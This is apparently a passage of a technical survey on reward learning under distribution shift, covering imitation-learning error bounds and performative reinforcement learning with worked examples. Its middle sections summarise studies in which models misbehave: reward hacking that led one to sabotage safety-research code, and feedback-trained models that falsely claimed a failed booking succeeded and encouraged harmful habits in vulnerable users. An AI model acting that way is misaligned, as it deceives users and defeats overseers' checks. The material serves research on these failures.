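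Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision when the change fixes certain variables at known values. Observing the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds. But Theorem 3 shows that the observer can't rule out any decision if they know that some part of the environment will change but not how.

These bounds assume that the observer knows what the agent wants. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the intended one in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers. A's advantage can then be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. Without any assumption about how the two measures relate, the data don't constrain the system's choice.

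### Do learners prefer the right simple reward?

Engineers often expect learning algorithms to favour simple rewards over extreme ones that fit equally well. Skalse and Abate argue that this helps if the true reward is also likely to be simple. But all the simple rewards that fit must also lead to the same behaviour in deployment, which is a demanding condition. In the wet-floor example, the reward without the extra penalty is simpler than the true reward, so a preference for simplicity sends the robot through the water.

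Simplicity also depends on how the learner represents the world. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. During training, they rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

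Getting the coin is the obvious goal to a person, but running to the right was evidently easier for the network to learn. The agent received the correct reward throughout, so this was not a failure of reward learning. The ambiguity was in which goal the agent's successful behaviour would end up serving. The same kind of inductive bias determines which reward a neural network learns from demonstrations.

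Large language models bring much more background knowledge to an ambiguous signal, which sometimes makes them generalise further than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The examples fit both a narrow lesson about code and a broad one about acting against people's interests. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same kind of code, but the user asked for it for a computer-security class, and the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared.

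MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar effect with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about how to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model began to misbehave in other settings, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Changing one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

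In both experiments, models trained on nearly the same behaviour acted very differently elsewhere, depending on what the context implied about the purpose of that behaviour. These models had no separate learned reward, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about reward learning. But they are evidence against relying on a general preference for simplicity. Whether a model's inductive bias helps depends on which lesson the model learns from the training examples, and an engineer can find that out only by testing the model in conditions where the possible lessons would lead to different behaviour.

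### Keeping every reward that fits

An engineer can keep all the plausible rewards, instead of trusting the learner to pick the right one, and have the agent act cautiously when they conflict. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They start with a reward written by a designer and treat it as evidence about the true reward rather than as the goal itself.

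They assume that the designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If the true reward is R\*, the designer writes R̃ with a probability proportional to

exp(β J\*(π̃)),

where π̃ is the policy that R̃ produces in training and J\* is its expected total under R\*. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible true reward is, given what the designer wrote.

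In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a robot's reward with grass and paths in mind but not lava, which does not occur in training. The reward is therefore not a reliable guide to the value of lava. A robot that takes it literally may drive straight across lava in deployment. One that uses inverse reward design treats lava as possibly good, bad or neutral, and goes round it.

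The delivery robot could treat a wet floor the same way. Suppose it considers only two possible penalties for crossing the short route when it is wet, 0 and 5, and picks the route with the best worst case.

| | Penalty of 0 | Penalty of 5 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When conditions change, the cautious robot takes the long route. On a dry floor, the two rewards agree, so it takes the short route as before.

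Once conditions change, planning for the worst case can lower the robot's reward. If the owner doesn't mind wet floors, the robot loses 2 points each time it takes the longer route to avoid one. Suppose both routes are wet and the penalty could be as high as 10. The worst case is −2 for the short route and −4 for the long one, so a robot that gets 0 for staying put refuses to deliver. If the true penalty is 5, the short route would have earned 3. The wider the range of rewards the robot considers, the more often it refuses to do anything unfamiliar. A narrow range avoids this but may leave out the true reward.

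The worst case also depends on a constant that the data don't determine. Adding 20 to both routes under the reward with the penalty changes no decision under that reward, but the totals become 23 and 26. The worst case is now 8 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so the robot drives through the water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by measuring all the rewards from a common reference point. Another solution is to compare how far each route could fall short of the best choice, instead of comparing totals. The short route could fall short by 3 and the long route by 2, whatever constant the learner adds.

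Calculating the probability that a designer would write a particular reward also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to solve a separate planning problem for each alternative reward to see how well it would have done in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore relied on approximations, even in small grid worlds.

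## How the agent's own actions change its conditions

In the examples so far, someone else changed the conditions, as when builders moved the corridors, but an agent can also change them itself. If it optimises a learned reward, it may seek out states that the training data barely covered. If it copies a demonstrator, its small mistakes can take it to states that the demonstrator never visited. The third possibility, and the only one that changes the dynamics, is that other people respond to the agent's actions, so that the world stops behaving as it did in training.

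### Low average error, high regret

Engineers often judge a learned reward by its average error on data like the training data. That average can be low even when the error on rare outcomes is large, and an optimiser makes those outcomes common if the learned reward overrates them.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A language model usually gives good answers, whose true reward is 0, and occasionally gives bad ones, whose true reward is −1. The learned reward is correct for the good answers but is +1 for the bad ones. If 1 answer in 1,000 is bad, the average squared error is only 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

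An engineer then trains the model to earn more of the learned reward, with a penalty of weight λ for departing from the original model. The best policy under this objective gives each answer x a probability proportional to

π(x) exp(r(x)/λ),

where π(x) is its original probability and r(x) is its learned reward. At λ = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of the bad answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Their total weight rises from 0.001 to about 22, against 0.999 for the good answers, so the trained model gives a bad answer about 96% of the time. Its average learned reward has gone up from 0.001 to 0.96, and its average true reward has gone down from −0.001 to −0.96.

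Regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (1/(2λ)) × C × Var(h − r),

where h is the true reward and the variance measures the error on the labelled data. C is a coverage factor. It compares how often an answer occurs after optimisation with how often it occurs in the labelled data, and takes the largest such ratio. (The definition covers models optimised for the learned reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two.) In the example, C is about 957, so the bound is 5 × 957 × 0.004 ≈ 19. The actual regret is about 1.6, including the penalty for departing from the original model. The bound is loose, but it shows that a small average error gives little protection when C is large.

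More labels of the same kind help only slowly. Suppose there are 100 different bad answers and each label corrects only the answer it covers. Another theorem by Dandapanthula and colleagues implies that, after 71,000 labels on the original model's typical answers, there is still at least a 95% chance that the trained model gives bad answers more than 70% of the time. About 1,500 labels are enough if the engineer chooses answers that could become common under some plausible reward. Choosing those answers requires an assumption about how wrong the learned reward might be, and they acknowledge that engineers typically cannot verify it.

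The strict claim about fixed environments still holds in this example, because unlimited labels would eventually cover every bad answer. But even unlimited labels may not be enough if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that the best approximation then depends on which answers people labelled.

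Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only represent a straight-line relationship between length and reward. If the original language model writes summaries of 20 to 80 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, however many summaries people compare. Training on this reward then keeps making the summaries longer, even past 100 words.

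Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to comparisons between answers that have become more common. If the trained model writes each of two summaries ten times as often as the original model did, the comparison between them counts 100 times as much. The method needs no new labels, and it improved results on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. It cannot do much about answers the original model almost never wrote, because there are hardly any comparisons to reweight.

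### Training a new agent on an old reward

Many methods train an agent while learning a reward from people's comparisons of the agent's own trajectories. The agent may end up behaving well even if the learned reward is poor. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch in the same environment.

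In one environment, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original agent better but the new agents worse. They suggest that nearly all the comparisons from a well-trained agent are between good runs, so the reward model has little evidence about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with.

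The other environment had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original agent rarely went into the outer room, so the data contained little information about that room's value. A single neural network sometimes wrongly assigned high reward to parts of the outer room, and some of the new agents earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the average was less prone to extreme values in unfamiliar states.

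Later work has found similar failures, though not in every case. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) reports that a reward learned from demonstrations failed to train a new agent even on the same task. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was only 0.18. In *EvIL* (2024), new agents trained on the final learned reward did badly on four simulated robots, and one agent ended with a negative total reward. Averaging several reward models and resetting the agent's policy during reward learning gave much better results.

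*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the test on hand-written rewards that the researchers had corrected with feedback. The corrected rewards mostly worked for new agents, but in a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used during the correction had.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, found the reverse. A new agent trained on a frozen reward reached 59.2% of its goals, while the agent originally trained alongside that reward reached only 4.2%, less than the 8.9% achieved by moving at random. The original agent's performance, whether good or bad, is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the reward.

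A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark does not reliably predict how well it will train a language model, either. *R-Align* (2026) describes training the same language model separately with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one trained model kept improving and the other got much worse. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

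*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's score on its benchmark strongly predicted how well the model picked the best of several answers from an existing language model. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family. The scores may have been more useful for picking answers because doing so probably stays closer to familiar data than training does.

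### How copying errors compound

An engineer can avoid optimising a doubtful reward by training the agent to copy the demonstrator directly. The agent then has no incentive to look for unfamiliar states, but it can still end up in them by mistake. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

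Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Let εₜ be the probability that the copy chooses a different action at step t, measured in the states the demonstrator visits. Let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps.

Until its first mistake, the copy sees exactly what the demonstrator would have seen, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. From then on, the copy may be in states for which it has no demonstrations. In the worst case, it pays an extra cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps in all. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

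ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from how long its consequences can last.

Suppose the delivery robot follows a painted line and leaves it by mistake on one step in a thousand. It has never seen how to get back, so every step from then on costs 1. On a trip of 100 steps the expected cost is about 4.9, and on a trip of 200 steps it is about 18.8, nearly four times as much. If the robot could get back to the line at once, so that each mistake cost only 1, the expected costs would be 0.1 and 0.2.

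In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved a better bound for cases where recovery is possible. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the copy's extra loss over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is its error rate in the states it visits itself. The copy therefore has to learn what to do after a mistake.

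Their method, DAgger, collects the necessary data by letting the copy act and asking the demonstrator what to do in each state it reaches. The copy then trains on the old and new answers together, and the process repeats. In the painted-line example, the demonstrator would say how to steer from a metre to the left of the line, a position that ordinary demonstrations never show.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

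The T² bound assumes a given error rate per step. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) start instead from a given number of complete demonstrations and show that the quadratic growth often disappears.

They consider the probability that the copy makes any mistake during a trip. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, and the copy completes 99% of trips without a mistake, it loses at most 1% of R on average, however long the trips are. But longer trips may make it harder to learn to complete a trip without a mistake.

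With the right training objective, they need not. The learner should choose the policy that gives the highest probability to the demonstrated actions, multiplied together over each trip. This is a common way to train a copy, and it is also how language models learn to predict text. Foster and colleagues prove that, for a demonstrator who does not act at random, the loss is at most

8R ln(2N/δ)/n,

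where N is the number of policies the learner considers, n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The length of the trip does not appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most about 8.5% of R, whether a trip takes ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, but still not to T².

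The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate policies is exactly the demonstrator's. It is also strongest when a single rule covers every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates multiplies with every step, so ln N grows in proportion to T. The quadratic growth then returns for rewards that accumulate at each step. In that case, asking the demonstrator for corrections can still help.

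Demonstrators who act partly at random are harder to copy over long tasks. When rewards accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed amount can grow with the square of the number of steps, even if one rule covers all the steps. Asking for corrections does not help in the worst case. However, a noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an optimal one does.

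Foster and colleagues also tested copies of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player on tasks of different lengths. With rewards scaled to the same total range, the loss did not grow with task length. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

A learned reward can help a lost agent recover, but it may not solve the remaining problem, because the states an agent reaches by mistake are often the ones where the reward is most ambiguous. In the earlier junction example, a robot that accidentally sets off the wrong way ends up at a junction on the long route, where the optimal demonstrations did not show which way to turn.

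### When the world responds to the policy

A prediction can change the thing it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. Its examples include recommender systems that change who uses a platform and how, and autonomous cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

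In their framework, deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π), with its own dynamics and rewards. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. An owner who deploys such a policy, waits for the environment to change and then retrains has no reason to change the policy. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the highest total reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces.

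A stable policy may not be optimal. Mandal and colleagues illustrate this with one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent takes a with probability θ, the rewards are

r(a) = 1/2 − kθ and r(b) = 1/2 + kθ,

where k is a small positive number. Suppose k is 0.2 and the agent takes a a quarter of the time. Then a is worth 0.45, b is worth 0.55 and the average is 0.525. An owner who retrains under these conditions will notice that b is better and switch to taking it every time. But the advantage of b depended on the agent sometimes taking a. Once θ is 0, both actions are worth 0.5, so the agent earns less than before. This policy is stable, because neither action is now better than the other.

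Retraining does not always settle down. Mandal and colleagues prove that it converges if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the learner adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty can be enormous. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed dynamics and a response of only 0.01 in the rewards per unit of change in behaviour, the theorem asks for a penalty weight of more than 75,000, which would swamp any reward of ordinary size. (Their experiments tested how convergence depends on the penalty in a small grid world.)

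More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy, since people rarely adapt all at once. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for aiming at stable policies that may be suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that finds an optimal policy.

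This research is about how to choose a policy when the learner can observe the rewards after each deployment. A learner that infers a reward once, from demonstrations, has a further problem, because its new policy may produce an environment where the reward's ambiguity matters.

### The shortcut that everyone takes

A policy that is harmless when one agent follows it can be harmful when a thousand do. Suppose 1,000 cars drive into a city each hour. The main road always takes 20 minutes. A shortcut takes 10 minutes when it is empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars that use it in that hour. A demonstrator who knows the shortcut takes it every day while everyone else stays on the main road. A company then trains a navigation system on this driver's trips and installs it in all 1,000 cars.

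| Cars on the shortcut | Minutes by shortcut | Minutes by main road | Average over all cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 250 | 15 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 500 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Every car does exactly what the demonstrator did, but takes 30 minutes instead of 10. The delay doesn't come from a copying error or from an optimiser exploiting a flaw in the reward.

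If the company retrains on the latest travel times and sends all the cars the same way, it will choose the main road. That empties the shortcut, so the next retraining sends everyone back to it. No policy that gives all the cars the same instruction is stable, which illustrates a remark in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a stable policy without randomness may not exist. Sending each car down the shortcut with probability 1/2 is stable, but the average trip still takes 20 minutes, the same as with no shortcut. A probability of 1/4 gives the shortest average trip, although any single driver on the main road would then save time by switching to the shortcut.

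The reward is ambiguous here too. One reward subtracts 1 for every minute of travel. Another subtracts 10 for taking the shortcut and 20 for taking the main road, whatever the traffic. The two give the same totals for a lone driver with an empty shortcut, so even a noisy demonstrator would behave the same way under both. When the shortcut takes 30 minutes, the first reward is higher for the main road, but the second is still higher for the shortcut, so a company that had learned the second would leave all its customers in the traffic jam.

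### Training methods that reward changing the world

A system may also improve its score by changing the people it serves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. The change may be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions. But a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score either by learning what its readers like or by making their tastes easier to predict.

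Whether a system learns to change its own conditions can depend on details of the training method. Krueger and colleagues built a simple test in which a program predicts two random numbers, both zero on average. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but removes a larger error later if the other number varies enough.

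Ordinary training passed the test, because it adjusted each prediction to reduce only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. This favoured learners that had made their own later predictions easier, and many of them failed the test. A similar test used an agent with a discount factor of zero, which was supposed to maximise only its immediate reward. Population-based training again led to behaviour that raised reward only later.

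In a simulated news recommender, the same training method produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Because Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommendations would change users, the result shows only that the training method can amplify such changes. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

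The performance measure stayed the same throughout these experiments. An owner who changes only the training software may therefore get an agent that alters its conditions, even if the previous agent did not.

### Influencing the people who give feedback

Language models can learn to influence the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users and then trained on their ratings.

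One task was to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues say this second set-up is unrealistic, but it shows a model changing a user's behaviour to change the user's later feedback.

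In a therapy task, only some users were vulnerable, meaning they gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits. Each conversation began with background that hinted at whether the user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while it gave the others appropriate advice. The problem would barely show in an average over all users.

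Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make the model seem safer than it was. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. All the users were simulated, so the experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often real users would reward harmful behaviour.

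The model trained directly on approval, so nobody had to choose among several rewards that fitted the data. A learner that infers a reward from ordinary conversations would have to make that choice. If the answers that please people in those conversations are also the ones that help them, a reward for helping users and a reward for pleasing them fit the ratings equally well. The best behaviour under each reward differs once an agent can please people without helping them.

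Changes in taste raise a similar problem. Suppose a reader values a careful article at 2 and a sensational one at 1, but after a month of sensational articles would value a sensational one at 3. One reward counts each article at the reader's original values, and another counts it at the reader's values at the time. An editor who has always published careful articles provides no evidence about which reward is right. With one article a month, the totals over a year are as follows.

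| | Original values | Values at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful articles all year | 24 | 24 |
| Sensational articles all year | 12 | 34 |

A recommender that has learned to use the reader's original values keeps publishing careful articles, while one that has learned to use the reader's values at the time gains 10 in reward by changing what the reader prefers. Asking the reader at the end of the year would not settle which reward is the true one, because by then the reader prefers sensational articles.

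### Is a world that responds still a fixed environment?

A defender of the fixed-environment argument can object that the environment in these examples never changed. The travel time on the shortcut has always depended on the number of cars, and readers have always been open to influence. If the state includes the traffic and the reader's tastes, then the rules by which people respond are part of the environment, and the dynamics are the same before and after deployment.

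The objection is correct as a matter of definition. Most responses can be included in the state this way, if necessary by recording everything that has happened so far. But the objection also makes the theorems about changed dynamics inapplicable, since the dynamics do not change once the state is enlarged.

But the argument that reward ambiguity is harmless also depends on the data determining which policies are optimal, and the larger environment has more states for the data to cover. When the state includes the number of cars, the two driving rewards look like this.

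| State | Reward based on minutes | Reward based on roads | In the training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the shortcut with 1 car | −10 | −10 | yes |
| On the shortcut with 1,000 cars | −30 | −10 | no |

The demonstrator never drove on a crowded shortcut, so the demonstrations don't determine the reward for doing so. Under this description, the crowded shortcut is a state that never occurred in training, much like the wet floor, rather than a change in travel times. The company also has new options, because it can decide how many cars to send down the shortcut, while the demonstrator controlled only one. Even with the environment redescribed this way, the same two rewards remain possible, and the same traffic jam could still result.

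Some states are out of reach even for a noisy demonstrator, though the defender might answer that it would eventually visit them all. A lone driver can't fill a road with 1,000 cars, however noisily he drives. An editor, though, could in principle change the reader's tastes by accident. Suppose this takes 30 sensational articles in a row, and a noisy editor picks a sensational one 12% of the time, independently each time. Fewer than one in 10²⁷ runs of 30 articles would be entirely sensational. The strict claim still holds in this case because unlimited data would include such runs, but no real data set would.

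The objection does show that an agent causes no new shift if it copies the demonstrator's behaviour exactly and at the same scale, even in a world that responds to everything it does. If the agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities in every state of the larger environment, every sequence of events, including other people's responses, is as likely as it was before. The agent can do this without knowing which of the fitting rewards is true.

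This holds only if other people respond to how the agent behaves and not to its being a machine. If pedestrians step out more readily in front of a driverless car because they trust it to stop, a car that drives exactly like a human will still face new conditions. In the larger description, the state includes whether the driver is a human or a machine, and the demonstrations contain only human drivers.

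An agent that copies the demonstrator exactly also cannot do better than the demonstrator. But doing better can change how people around the agent behave. A delivery robot that optimises the learned reward avoids the noisy demonstrator's detours, so 12 more of every 100 trips pass the people who work along the short corridor. Those people may start closing the corridor door. If the demonstrations never included a closed door, the robot's next choice depends on a part of the reward that the demonstrations did not determine.

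## Long-running and open-ended deployment

In a longer deployment, the agent's surroundings have more time to change in response to it, and unusual events are more likely to occur. The people along the corridor might take a month to start closing the door, so a one-day trial would never include a closed door. Stopping the agent partway through a task can also matter if it learned its reward from tasks that finished naturally.

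### Where a run stops

Over T steps, the rewards that potential shaping adds sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state and s_T is the last one. The second term is the same whatever the agent does. The first term depends on the agent's choices if those choices affect where the run stops.

In training, every trip of the delivery robot ends at the recipient's desk. Skalse and colleagues require terminal states to have a potential of zero, so the first term vanishes. (The requirement has a purpose. If the desk had a positive potential and trips varied in length, shaping would favour arriving sooner, and a noisy demonstrator's behaviour would reveal it.)

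Suppose the lobby has a potential of 20 and every other state has 0. To save time, the owner retrains the robot in a simulator that stops each run after two steps. In two steps the robot can either deliver the parcel by the short route or go and stand in the lobby. With γ = 0.9, the totals are as follows.

| | True reward | Added by shaping | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short route to the desk | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
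| Two steps to the lobby | −1.9 | 16.2 | 14.3 |

The robot goes to the lobby and delivers nothing. In training, a robot that entered the lobby had to leave to reach the desk, and leaving carried a penalty of 20. The simulator stops this run before the robot incurs that penalty. The building, its dynamics and the discount factor are unchanged.

With discounting, the bonus shrinks as runs get longer. At γ = 0.9, the lobby adds 7.0 to a run of ten steps and 0.1 to a run of 50. At γ = 0.99, it adds 12.1 to a run of 50 steps, and without discounting it always adds 20. But these figures measure the bonus from the start of the run. A robot that knows when the cut-off is coming looks ahead from its present step. Two steps before the end, the lobby is worth 16.2 at γ = 0.9, however long the run has lasted. Such a robot could deliver parcels normally for most of a shift and then head for the lobby.

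The training software can correct for this by treating the cut-off as an interruption and adding an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing from the last state. Under the shaped reward this estimate is lower by Φ(s_T), which cancels the bonus exactly if the estimate is accurate. Letting the robot run forever also works, because with discounting γᵀ shrinks to zero. As far as shaping is concerned, a deployment with no end is therefore safer than one that stops at arbitrary points.

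The same formula explains why noisy comparisons of fragments reveal shaping. If the shaped reward were the true one, a labeller would strongly prefer a fragment that ends in the lobby to a similar one that ends in the corridor. Cut-offs therefore do harm only if they first appear after the learner has settled on a reward.

### More steps, more surprises

Suppose each step of the robot's work has a 0.1% chance of bringing a condition that never occurred in training, and that the steps are independent. The chance of meeting at least one such condition in T steps is

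1 − 0.999ᵀ,

which is about 10% for 100 steps, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A rate of 0.1% is also easy to miss beforehand. Even 3,000 independent training steps would contain no such condition about 5% of the time.

The 63% depends heavily on steps being independent, and real conditions tend to last. If a wet floor stays wet for 100 steps on average, but only 0.1% of all steps are wet, the chance of meeting a wet floor in 1,000 steps falls to about 1%. If a cleaner wets the floor for exactly one step in every 1,000, the chance rises to 100%. The average number of wet steps in 1,000 is one in all three cases, so the average is more reliable than the 63%.

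The rate may also rise during a run, for example as a wheel wears down or a memory fills up. A thousand tests of 100 steps contain as many steps as one run of 100,000, but they would miss any rise that comes after step 100. Late steps are a further concern with an agent that copies a demonstrator, because its mistakes lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more mistakes.

An untrained condition causes harm only if the rewards that fit the training data disagree about it and the learner has picked a wrong one. Suppose an untrained condition comes up in one step in 1,000, the rewards disagree about one in 20 of these conditions, and the learner picks wrongly in half of those. The chance of harm is then 0.0025% per step, or about 2.5% over 1,000 steps and 92% over 100,000.

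The harm from an encounter depends on whether the agent can recover. A robot that drives through a wet corridor loses 3 points and then starts its next trip normally, so its average loss per trip stays the same however long it works. A robot that finds the new wing from the earlier example never leaves, because the learned reward there is too high. If each step carries a 0.1% chance of finding the wing, the robot spends on average 37% of a 1,000-step run there, and 57% of a 2,000-step run.

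The 92% figure is flawed because it treats each encounter as a new draw. The learned reward does not change between encounters, so a robot with the wrong penalty for wet floors has it on every wet day. If wet floors were the only condition missing from training, and the learner had an even chance of picking the wrong penalty, the chance of ever doing harm could not exceed 50%, however long the robot ran. Harm becomes nearly certain only if the robot keeps encountering new kinds of conditions.

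### Worlds larger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) gives a reason to expect deployment to differ from training. The hypothesis, as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data, according to a summary of a talk by Javed published by Amii (2023), a Canadian research institute. Javed concluded that if the hypothesis is true, algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are promising.

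In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Koop and Silver studied agents that keep adjusting to recent experience even though the environment is fixed. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a simple example in which a fixed, unknown number p governs everything the agent observes. An agent with unlimited memory gradually learns p, while one with very little memory can only track the latest observation.

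Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p = 0.8. The first agent works this out, guesses heads every time and is right 80% of the time. An agent with one bit of memory remembers the last flip and guesses the same again, so it is right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). It keeps changing its guess for as long as the flips continue, even though p stays the same.

This matters for reward ambiguity because the theorems about fixed environments assume that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and a small agent has to leave some of that out. Suppose the robot's lift is crowded 30% of the time in the morning and 70% in the evening, but the learner's state description doesn't include the time of day. If demonstrations come equally from mornings and evenings, the lift seems to be crowded half the time. The two lift rewards from earlier, only one of which depends on the crowd,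 then look the same.

The owner now moves the robot to the evening shift, and the two rewards no longer have the same average. A learner that recorded the hour would have distinguished them, since a noisy demonstrator who disliked crowds would have called the lift less often in the evening than in the morning. The shift is harmless for that learner because it only changes how often the robot starts in familiar states, but for a learner that didn't record the hour, it changes the dynamics.

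*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines problems in which an agent should never stop learning. It starts from a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis, such as every policy that a particular neural network can represent. A learning agent switches between members of the basis as it gains experience. Some agents eventually settle on one member permanently, while a continual learning agent never stops switching. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents are continual learners.

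Their main example has several underlying environments, with the walls and rewards in different places. The environment has a 0.1% chance of switching at every step, and the agent gets no signal when it does. Abel and colleagues ran 250 trials with ten environments and two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. One version kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, and the other gradually stopped. The version that kept adjusting earned more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call "unsurprising".

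Both versions received the true reward at every step, so they could detect when it had moved. An agent that works from a frozen learned reward gets no such feedback. It can notice that a wall has moved and find a way round it, but it cannot learn by exploring whether the owner minds wet floors. Continual learning without new evidence about the reward may even make things worse, because the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong reward in new conditions.

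#### Objections to the big-world argument

Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the chosen basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, any continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. For example, suppose we add to the basis a policy that remembers recent rewards and changes course when they fall. An agent could adopt that policy once and never switch again, while behaving exactly as before. Abel and colleagues reply that any definition of learning probably needs some arbitrary reference point, and that in practice memory and computing power restrict the choice of basis. That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it also means that the claim "the world keeps changing" is partly about how someone built the agent, and giving the agent more memory can make the claim false.

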